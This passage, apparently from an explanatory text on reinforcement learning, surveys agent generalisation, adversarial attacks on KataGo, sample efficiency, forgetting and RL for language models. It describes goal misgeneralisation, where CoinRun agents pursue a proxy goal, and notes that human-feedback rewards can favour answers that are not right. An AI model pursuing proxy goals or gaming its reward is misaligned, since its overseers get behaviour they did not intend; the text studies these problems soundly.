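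Forcing the agent to take occasional random actions during training also narrowed the gap, by more than standard remedies such as dropout did. The number of levels an agent needs varies with the task. In randomly generated mazes, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones. The gap closed when agents trained on around 128,000 mazes.

The same laboratory then built Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In one experiment, the researchers imitated an Atari game by presenting the levels in a fixed order, so that an agent always began at the first level and had to complete each level to reach the next. Agents became competent at the first several levels of most games. But when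 the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. A high score on a fixed game therefore cannot rule out that an agent has merely memorised a route, though this experiment doesn't prove that every Atari agent has done so.

In simple games, agents that practise on enough levels can become about as good at new levels as at familiar ones, provided the same program generates both.

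### Familiar rules in a new layout

A person who can play Breakout can still play it if somebody moves the paddle up a little. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested whether A3C, the model-free method on which UNREAL was built, could do the same. They trained it on ordinary Breakout, then changed the layout without training it further. The ball moved as before, and the sources of reward stayed the same.

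A3C averaged 0.6 points per game when the paddle was a few pixels higher, 9.6 when a wall stood in the middle of the screen, and 6.8 when the bricks formed a small target that moved to a new place after each hit. The researchers' own system, the Schema Network, averaged 41.4, 35.2 and 21.4 in the same three layouts. It learns small rules of cause and effect between objects, such as what happens to a ball that touches the paddle, and it could plan with them in every new layout because they were still true.

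A3C had apparently learned which moves suited the arrangements it had encountered. Kansky and colleagues conclude that it had not learned that its actions control the paddle and that the paddle controls the ball. The structure of such networks makes this plausible. In DQN, the convolutional filters can detect a paddle anywhere, but the next layer has separate weights for each place on the screen, and the weights for the new height were not trained with a paddle there.

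Another experiment tested what the agents had learned about rewards. During training, bricks of six colours added a point and bricks of two colours subtracted one, with all the bricks in random positions. The researchers then put the good bricks on one half of the wall and the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good half and averaged 5.8 points, while A3C showed no preference and averaged −3.8.

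The comparison was not entirely even, because the Schema Network received a list of objects instead of a picture. Its designers had already divided the screen into balls, bricks and walls. When A3C received similar information, its score with the raised paddle rose to 11.1, but it gained little or nothing with the central wall or the moving target. A3C also trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what DQN had for each Atari game. Kansky and colleagues do not report its score on ordinary Breakout, so it is unclear how much skill A3C lost when the game changed.

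### Running right instead of fetching the coin

A3C played badly in the new layouts. An agent can also stay skilful but use its skill for the wrong purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun with the coin always in its usual place at the right-hand end of the level, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

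Their training had given them no reason to do otherwise. Every run that reached the coin also reached the end, so "get the coin" and "go right" predicted the same reward, and going right is probably easier to learn because it doesn't require the network to recognise anything. The agents had learned how to get through a level but had a substitute for its purpose. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. By their definition, it occurs when an agent earns little reward in the new environment and

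probability of its path, if it is pursuing some goal > probability of its path, if it is following some arbitrary rule

They calculated both sides for a small grid. One agent walked straight to where the goal used to be. Its path had a probability of about e⁻¹⁴ on the left-hand side and e⁻³⁰ on the right, so it counted as pursuing a goal. Another agent had memorised one route and got stuck when it started from a new place. Its figures were e⁻⁷² and e⁻⁶⁹, so it counted as having lost its skill. The calculation is impractical in large environments, where researchers have to judge an agent's goal from its behaviour.

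An agent running right will often bump into the coin, so its success rate can wrongly suggest that it is looking for the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The researchers think the small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the standard agent missed a coin, it ran straight past it.

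"Go right" describes only part of what the network learned. The agents had both a policy and a value estimate, and the two learned different substitutes for the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested them separately. In 950 images from the game, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimated value, which was highest near the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 trials, moving away from the place with the highest estimated value.

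Some variety in training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. However, in a maze game where the cheese had always been in the top right-hand corner, agents kept using the location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area. Designers also have to know which feature to vary. The coin's position is an obvious choice in CoinRun once somebody has pointed it out, but in a realistic environment many features happen to accompany reward.

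Training sometimes leaves the goal ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than color, and the agent could not have learned that from its training.

### Superhuman Go players with a blind spot

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether a program that plays itself millions of times has met every important kind of position in Go, a game that doesn't change. They used KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which learns from self-play and searches before each move, much as AlphaZero does.

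The researchers trained an opponent, the *adversary*, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but had no access to its weights. The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it, but it won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at this setting. With ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

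In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a group that closes into a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy by studying the games. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server without a computer's help, and could win even after giving it a head start of nine stones.

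KataGo appears to have learned a way of judging whether a group is safe that works for ordinary groups but fails for rings. When the researchers broke a ring by changing a single stone, activity changed sharply in a few channels of one layer. Training KataGo on ring positions altered the same channels, which suggests that they are involved in the error, but the researchers have not worked out the faulty calculation. As with MuZero's model, the error probably comes from a lack of experience, because KataGo played only against itself and seldom tried to capture a ring.

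Repairs have had limited success. KataGo's developer changed a small share of its training games to start from ring positions, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired program with a variation on the same trick.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues retested this repair after KataGo had practised for longer, and tested two other repairs. The newest version they tested, from May 2024, lost 56% of games to another ring attack, even with 65,536 simulations per move. They also found an attack with no ring, in which an earlier version needlessly gave away two stones. It could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

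For the second repair, the researchers trained KataGo and its attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final version beat all the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the defence, beat it in 81% of games at 512 simulations per move. Finally, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which doesn't share its built-in assumptions about images. The new network reached professional strength but was also vulnerable to the ring.

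More search and more training on ring positions make the attacks harder to carry out. But none of the repairs gave KataGo a general grasp of rings, even with many examples, whereas a human beginner can learn to defend a ring from a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program explores little when its opponent has the same strengths and reasons the same way.

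### Training on a whole space of games

If agents fail when training is too narrow, designers can try to make it much broader. DeepMind did this with XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) presents it as a way to train broadly capable agents without human demonstrations.

Each task in XLand combines a landscape with movable objects, a goal for every player, and a set of other players. The generator builds goals from simple conditions, such as holding a black cube, standing near a yellow sphere or being able to see an opponent. It can join conditions with "and" and offer alternatives with "or". At each moment,

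reward = 1 if every condition in at least one alternative holds, and 0 otherwise

This simple scheme covers many familiar games. In hide-and-seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay unseen. The agent is goal-conditioned, so it can pursue a different goal in every game.

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn from, so the training program tests each candidate task on the current agent and a weaker comparison policy. It keeps a task if the agent often outscores the comparison policy but does not yet reliably score well. This rules out tasks on which neither earns anything or both succeed. The selection changes as the agent improves. DeepMind also trained agents in generations, each starting by imitating the best agent from the previous one. According to DeepMind, each agent in the last generation had played about 700,000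 different games in 4,000 worlds across 200 billion steps.

The researchers judged progress by percentiles of the scores across many tasks, because an average can hide complete failure at some of them. The final agents failed completely at only a small percentage of the tasks held back from training, and all of those were also impossible for people. Avoiding complete failure is a modest standard, since an agent can earn some reward without playing well. All the tasks also used XLand's physics and its stock of conditions, so although XLand games vary widely, success at a new one does not show what the agent would do in Breakout.

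### Adapting within a few attempts

XLand's agents had to handle a new game on the first attempt. AdA, a DeepMind agent from 2023, gets several attempts and can use the early ones to learn how the game works. It plays in a later version of XLand, where hidden rules can make two objects vanish or turn into something else when they touch.

Each task consists of a series of *trials*. The world resets after every trial, but the agent's memory does not. The memory is a transformer that can refer back to the agent's past observations, actions and rewards. Training rewards performance over the whole series, so it favours policies that experiment early and then exploit what they find. The weights are fixed at test time, so everything the agent learns about a new task is in its memory.

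Suppose an agent could bring together any of three pairs of objects. Only one pair produces the object it needs, and it has time to test one pair per trial. Without a memory, its chance of success is 1/3 on every trial. With a memory, it can avoid pairs that failed and repeat the one that worked, so its chance rises from 1/3 on the first trial to 2/3 on the second and 1 on the third.

AdA needed training on a huge scale to learn to adapt like this. DeepMind drew its tasks from a pool of 25 billion, again choosing those at the edge of AdA's ability. The largest AdA network had about half a billion weights. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares AdA with people on 30 new hand-written tasks. Both improved over repeated trials on most tasks, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's, particularly over the first few trials.

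For that comparison, the researchers also rescaled the scores by the best result for each type of player, to allow for systematic differences between AdA and people. The rescaled scores show how quickly each approached its own best performance, not how good that performance was. AdA also had billions of steps of practice in XLand, which the people lacked. Its result is still important because it shows that RL can train a network to do some learning after its weights are fixed. It doesn't show that AdA could adapt as quickly to a world with different kinds of rules. XLand's programmers chose its kinds of rules in advance, and learned simulators such as Genie may offer more variety.

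### Many skills from recordings

Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, is broad in a different sense, because a single network with one set of weights plays Atari games, captions pictures, holds simple conversations and stacks blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks.

Gato learned these skills from recordings, not by trial and error. The researchers turned pictures, text, joint positions and button presses into sequences of tokens and trained a transformer to predict the recorded text and actions. The training error was the same cross-entropy that AlphaZero uses to train its policy. Most of the recordings of games and control tasks came from RL agents each trained on one task. Those agents had already done the exploring, so Gato's range is mainly evidence of how many separate skills one network can store.

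To test whether Gato's earlier training helped it learn new tasks, the researchers kept four tasks out of that training, then trained it further on recordings of them. The earlier training helped on some, but not on the Atari game Boxing, which the researchers suggested may have looked too different from the other data. An agent that can do 604 tasks it has practised may be extremely useful, but showing that it is general requires evidence from tasks unlike those.

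### Exploring first and answering questions later

TD-MPC2 showed that an agent can earn a good score with an inaccurate model. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called WorldTest that separates learning about an environment from performing in it. The agent first explores without reward for as long as it likes, and can reset the environment at any time. It is then given a task in an altered version of that environment. Its score depends only on what it does in that task, so people and machines can take the same test, however they represent what they know.

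AutumnBench, the first version of the test, has 43 small grid worlds. Some resemble Atari games, and others simulate things like growing plants. Each world has three tasks. In the first, the agent watches a sequence with parts of the picture hidden and has to pick the correct ending from six options. In the second, a rule changes partway through and the agent has to identify when. In the third, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

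Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models with extended reasoning: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human score was higher than every model's in all 43 worlds and on all three kinds of task. They describe the human score as close to the maximum, while the models often failed. Spending more on computation didn't reliably help, since in 18 of the worlds scores did not rise steadily from the cheapest model to the most expensive.

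This human score is the 80th percentile of results from about 20 people on each problem, which the researchers used to reduce the effect of people who made little effort. On a problem marked right or wrong, the human score is full marks even if only about a quarter of the people solved it. Each model had one attempt per problem and received lists of colour names, while people saw coloured grids. The comparison shows that engaged people can solve these problems, but it probably exaggerates the gap between the models and an average participant.

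Resetting the world and waiting to see what happened each made up about an eighth of the different actions people took. For every model, the two together made up less than 7%, and Claude never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as one would to test the effect of a single change, while the models did this much less. The models also sometimes noticed that a new observation contradicted a rule they had inferred, but relied on the rule anyway. Warrier and colleagues note that they have not shown that resetting causes better learning.

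None of the five models had practised in these worlds as an RL agent would. The researchers gave a program the true rules of each world to find the best result that an agent such as DreamerV3 could achieve by prediction on the hidden-picture and rule-change tasks, but they did not report results for DreamerV3 itself. The language models all date from 2025 and have since been superseded. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, another test in which systems must work out unfamiliar games, rose steeply during 2026, so the gap on AutumnBench may be very different for current models.

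## How much experience learning takes, and what is forgotten

AdA could adapt to a new task in a few attempts, but only after billions of steps of practice in similar worlds. Most deep RL agents need far more practice at each game than a person does. A learner is more *sample efficient* if it needs less experience to reach a given level of skill. Sample efficiency matters most outside games, where each attempt can cost money or hurt somebody.

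### The Frostbite comparison

In the Atari game Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping onto moving white ice floes, then has to get inside it before time runs out. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) used this game to compare DQN with a person. DQN trained on 924 hours of play, while DeepMind's professional games tester practised for about two hours. DQN still reached less than 10% of the tester's score.

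Later versions of DQN reached 83% and 96%, but they also learned slowly. The 83% version was below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play, and reached about 46% after 231 hours. The tester's average score was 4,335 points. Two of the researchers tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. One scored 3,520 after about five minutes of practice and 7,810 after 15 minutes. The other scored 4,060 after about five minutes and 6,710 within 20 minutes.

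Two people's scores are only anecdotal evidence, and most of what the tester knew came from before the two hours of practice. The tester had probably played some of the games already, and anyone who plays Frostbite knows that falling into icy water is bad. DQN started from random weights, so it had to learn to see as well as to play. Frostbite was also one of DQN's worst games, and it had easily beaten the tester on Breakout. But Frostbite's scoring helped DQN by awarding points for each white floe, whereas a person can work out without those points that the aim is to build an igloo.

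Lake and colleagues suggest that people quickly form a model of a game's objects and goals, which they can then use for other purposes. Someone who can play Frostbite can also try for the lowest possible score, or try to beat a friend by only a few points. DQN would need retraining for each of these goals.

### Taking away what people already know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on prior knowledge. They designed a game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then redrew it to hide familiar cues, without changing the layout or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

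| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects had misleading appearances, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
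| All these visual cues were missing | about 20 | about 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone took the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. The last version was so frustrating that many people gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many who finished said they managed it only by memorising the game.

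Hiding these cues might simply have made the picture harder to interpret, so the researchers also tested a curiosity-driven RL agent, using a smaller game because the original was too hard for it. Disguising the objects or the empty space, or surrounding the objects with decoys, made no significant difference to the agent. The agent took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, which Dubey and colleagues attribute to the assumption of visual similarity built into its convolutional network.

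Prior knowledge explains a good deal of the human advantage, but it's hard to say how much. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about four million with either. Even with the unfamiliar graphics, then, the agent needed about 600 times as many actions as people did. But people still knew that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a character left, and that games have goals. The experiment can't show how much of their remaining advantage came from this knowledge and how much from a better way of learning.

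Prior knowledge can also mislead players. In another small game, players assumed that the goal was to reach a princess and went straight to her. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it happened to find prizes hidden in the empty space.

### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent about as much practice as the tester had. The agent may take 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, which is 111 minutes of play and a 500th of DQN's training. Researchers then convert its score in each game as follows:

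normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

A score of 1 means the agent played as well as the human tester. MuZero did badly when limited to two hours of play, with a median score of 0.23. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, a modified version of MuZero and the first agent to beat the tester's mean and median scores under that limit.

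| Agent | Mean | Median | Games above human level | Frostbite score (human: 4,335) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.56 | 0.23 | 5 | 255 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 1.94 | 1.09 | 14 | 296 |
| BBF (2023) | 2.25 | 0.92 | 12 | 2,385 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 2.43 | 1.29 | 15 | 1,136 |

EfficientZero's most important change to MuZero was to also train the model to predict, after an action, the state it computes from the real next frame. MuZero's training targets provide little information per step, while this added target gives the model hundreds of numbers to learn from. The approach is close to the idea behind JEPA.

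The second change was to predict the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, it is easy to see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball but hard to predict in which frame the point will be lost. The third change was to use fewer of a stored game's rewards the older the game is, because older games were played by earlier and usually worse policies. EfficientZero estimates the later rewards with a new search.

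Ye and colleagues removed each change in turn. Removing the matching of states lowered the mean from 1.94 to 0.88, while removing either of the other changes lowered it to about 1.5. They also trained a decoder to redraw the screen from the model's predicted states. The decoder could recover the basic picture only when the states had been trained to match, so the added objective made the model retain far more about what would happen next.

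*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agent can make similar gains without a world model or search. Its agent, BBF, is an existing model-free agent with a much larger network and more frequent updates. DQN makes one update for every four actions, while BBF makes eight for every action, or 32 times as many. To stop the network fitting its early experience too closely, BBF partly resets it every 40,000 updates. Each reset gives the last layers new random weights and moves the convolutional layers' weights halfway towards random values. The network then relearns from stored experience.

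BBF also predicts its own future representations, much as EfficientZero does, and removing either this prediction or the resets substantially lowered its score. Enlarging the earlier agent's network without other changes made its performance collapse. Across 55 Atari games, BBF performed roughly as well after two hours of play per game as DQN did after 256 hours. Of these games, 29 were outside the 26-game benchmark, so BBF's design was not merely tuned to the benchmark.

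Scores vary widely between games, which the averages don't show. EfficientZero scored 414.1 points at Breakout against the tester's 30.5, so its normalised score was (414.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 14.3. Breakout alone adds 0.55 to EfficientZero's mean over 26 games. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore prefer the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results. By that measure EfficientZero scored 1.02, almost the same as BBF's 1.045.

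Agents still score well below the human tester in some games. In Frostbite, BBF got just over halfway from random play to the tester's score, and EfficientZero V2 got a quarter of the way. In Private Eye, where the tester scored 69,571, none of the four agents in the table reached 100. The benchmark also leaves out games that need sophisticated exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

Progress on the averages seems to have slowed. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) improved the search and used it more to re-estimate the value of old experience. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as the record holder. Agents that practise inside a world model but do not search also improved, but scored lower. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) reported a mean of 1.62 and a median of 0.77, and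 *Simulus* (2025) a mean of 1.645.

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks together and averaged their value estimates. The group had an interquartile mean of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for one BBF network and 0.72 for a single network about as large as all five. To save computation, the researchers made only a quarter as many updates per action as the full BBF, so the group fell short of BBF's published 1.045. The group also needed about eight times as much computation as a single network. Like BBF's frequent updates, this shows that designers can often get more out of limited experience by using more computation. That is worthwhile for a robot whose time is expensive, but it doesn't mean the agent learns as a person does.

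### What the designers supplied

Dubey and colleagues conclude that agents would learn faster if designers gave them prior knowledge. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, made a similar case in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). DeepMind had described its Go programs as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus objected that DeepMind had built in the rules of the game, a tree search, and a convolutional network suited to patterns on a board.

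MuZero matched AlphaZero even though it had to learn how a move changes the game. But its designers still supplied the tree search, the convolutional network, the layout of the board, the list of legal moves at the root of the search, and the reward. MuZero also practised in the real game, where a program that knew the rules determined the result of each move.

In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, DeepMind's chief executive described AlphaGo as a hybrid that combines neural networks with built-in methods such as tree search. The dispute is over which built-in parts help and whether learning could replace them.

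Marcus's wider proposal was that machines should start with general concepts such as objects, places and causes. He did not want designers to program in the rules of Go, so MuZero is weak evidence against that proposal. Kansky and colleagues' Schema Network supports him to some extent, since it received a list of objects and coped with new Breakout layouts on which A3C failed. Decoys that hid the objects also slowed Dubey's players more than any other single change. EfficientZero, however, more than tripled MuZero's mean score without any built-in concept of an object. Its designers instead changed what the network had to learn to predict.

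Evidence from infants doesn't settle the matter either. Dubey and colleagues note that babies as young as two months expect objects to hold together as they move, long before they can recognise particular objects quickly and accurately. The concept of an object may be innate, or evolution may have given babies a brain that learns it easily. By two months they have already been awake for several hundred hours, which is not much less than the 924 hours DQN spent on Frostbite.

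### Learning one game and losing another

A person who can play Breakout can still play it after learning Frostbite, but a neural network trained on one game and then on another usually gets much worse at the first. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and a network with two weights can illustrate it.

Suppose the network estimates the value of a move as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The feature x₁ is 1 when something is moving towards the player, and x₂ is 1 only in game B. In game A, the features are (1, 0) and the correct value is 1. If both weights start at zero, training on game A gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

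In game B, the features are (1, 1) and the correct value is 3. The network's estimate is 1, so gradient descent raises both weights equally until w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The estimate for game B is now correct, but the network has forgotten game A, whose estimate has risen from 1 to 2 although its correct value is still 1.

The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 would have been right for both games. Training would have found them if it had mixed stored examples from game A with new ones from game B, because each error in game A would have pushed w₁ back towards 1. Experience replay protects DQN from this kind of forgetting while it learns a single game. But an agent that runs for years would need an enormous memory to store all its experience, and more and more computation to keep training on it.

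*Elastic weight consolidation* protects old skills without storing old examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). It adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary error on task B, and the sum is over all the weights. θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ, the weight's *Fisher information*, measures how strongly the outputs on task A depend on that weight. The designer chooses λ to set how much keeping the old skill matters compared with learning the new one. The penalty grows as a weight moves away from its old value, and it grows faster for weights that matter more to task A.

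In the example, a small change in w₁ changes the output in game A by the same amount, while a change in w₂ has no effect there. So F₁ is 1 and F₂ is 0, and the loss for game B becomes

(w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)²

This is zero only when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the solution that works for both games. The penalty holds w₁ in place and leaves w₂ free to change.

The method works so well here because there is a spare weight. If the network had only w₁, no single value could suit both games. With λ = 2, the loss would be (w₁ − 3)² + (w₁ − 1)², which is lowest at w₁ = 2, so both estimates would be wrong by 1. As tasks accumulate, fewer weights are free to change. The method must also record the old weights when a task ends, and outside the laboratory a task may have no clear end. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the method to train one network on several Atari games in turn, but that network did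 not do as well as a separate network for each game.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, which is a separate problem from forgetting old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks. In one experiment, each task was to tell apart two new kinds of picture, such as two species of animal. Although the later tasks were no harder, a network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers.

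The same problem appeared in RL when the researchers trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot walk and changed the friction of the ground every two million steps. The agent did well at first but eventually did very badly. In such networks, many units stop responding to any input, some weights grow very large, and the remaining units increasingly duplicate one another. A newly initialised network has small, varied weights that gradient descent can easily adjust, and long training gradually removes this advantage.

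Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps restoring a little of that initial variety. Alongside ordinary gradient descent, the program maintains a running estimate of how useful each hidden unit is:

u ← ηu + (1 − η) × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's activity, the w's are its outgoing weights, and η, a number just below 1, makes the score change slowly. A unit that is rarely active, or whose activity hardly affects the next layer, gets a low score. The program occasionally replaces one of the lowest-scoring units with a new one. If it replaces one in 100,000 units per update, a layer of 500 units gets a new unit about every 200 updates.

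The new unit has random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so adding it does not change the network's output. Its usefulness also starts at zero, so the program does not replace it until it has had time to learn. Networks trained this way kept learning over thousands of picture tasks. The walking agent also coped with the changing friction when the researchers combined the method with a mild penalty on large weights.

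Loss of plasticity is one reason it is hard to get more out of limited experience. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) measures the ratio of the largest weight in each layer to the weight at the 99th percentile. The more often the networks reused their stored experience, the faster this ratio grew, so a few weights came to dominate. The paper proposes resetting a layer's affected weights when the ratio gets too high.

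BBF's resets are a cruder solution to the same problem. They discard much of what the network has learned, but BBF can relearn it because it keeps its entire two hours of experience in memory. An agent that has been working for years could do this only if it had kept all its experience. Continual backpropagation suits such an agent better because it changes only a few little-used units at a time.

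### A world too big to learn in advance

Most deployed AI systems avoid both problems by not changing their weights after training. Richard Sutton, who helped found RL and took part in the *Nature* study, believes this is a mistake. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their *big world hypothesis*. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and must be updated continually.

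An agent too small to store a repeating pattern can predict it far better by continuing to learn than by keeping a fixed estimate, even if the pattern never changes. Suppose an agent can store only one number, its estimate of the next reward, and the reward alternates between 0 for 1,000 steps and 10 for 1,000 steps. The best fixed estimate is 5, which gives a squared error of 25 at every step. An agent that corrects a tenth of its error at each step is wrong by 10 just after each change, then by 9, then by 8.1. Its squared errors add up to about 526 over the 1,000 steps, or 0.53 per step.

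A larger agent could store both numbers and a rule for when to switch between them, and would then need no further learning. The argument depends on how much of the world a network can capture before deployment, and on how well it can handle the rest without changing its weights. AdA adapted to new tasks using only its memory. Sutton and Javed would expect any such system to meet situations that its training and memory cannot cover, but no experiment has shown how soon the largest networks would meet them.

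Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The *Nature* experiments don't show this, because they mainly measured how well networks learned new tasks, not how well they remembered old ones. Replacing little-used units might erase a skill the agent hasn't needed for a while, since a unit that matters only in Breakout would look useless while the agent played Frostbite for a long time.

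Demis Hassabis agrees that agents need to keep learning, although he expects large pretrained models to be a key part of the solution. He told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". He thinks it is not enough to put a user's data into the model's context (the text it can refer to while it answers), and that ideally the model itself would change over time. In February, Observer (2026) quoted him as saying that today's models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world".

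When Kantrowitz asked how the problem might be solved, Hassabis pointed to AlphaZero and its relatives as the best earlier work, since one version had gone on to learn from what it already knew. But he cautioned that games are much easier than the real world and that such methods may not work there. AlphaZero could play as many new games as it needed, each with the same rules and a clear result. An assistant that learns from its users would have to handle changing tasks and unclear feedback while keeping the skills it already had.

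## Reinforcement learning applied to language models

The large pretrained models that Hassabis expects to be part of the solution learn from text before they learn from their own actions. In *pretraining*, a transformer processes trillions of words and learns to predict each *token* (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. To predict the next line of a chemistry textbook or a computer program, the network has to learn some chemistry and programming. This knowledge is broad but second-hand, because people did the experiments and wrote down what they found.

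RL works much better when it starts from a pretrained language model. A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible answers of ten tokens, so a network with random weights would almost never write a correct proof. It would have no reward to learn from and would be stuck, as DQN was in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. A pretrained model already gives most of its probability to sensible continuations, so some of its attempts succeed and RL can make those more likely.

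At first, the reward usually came from human opinion. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to rank a model's answers, trained a second network to predict the rankings, and used its output as the reward. An answer can receive a high reward without being right, and the model gets better at finding such answers the more it trains.

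### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a short program can often check whether an answer is correct. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used such checks to train R1-Zero, the first version of the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a pretrained model problems with known answers, without showing it how to reason through them. They rewarded it for getting the final answer right and for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

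The method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones.

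| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, but the model learns nothing from questions it always or never solves. Designers therefore need questions that the model solves only some of the time, as DeepMind did when it chose tasks for XLand.

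The group average replaces the value function used in agents such as A3C, so DeepSeek does not have to train a second large network to estimate values. However, the feedback is coarse because every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a correct answer includes a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too.

To keep a single group from changing the model too much, GRPO limits each update. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one and A is the advantage, training maximises

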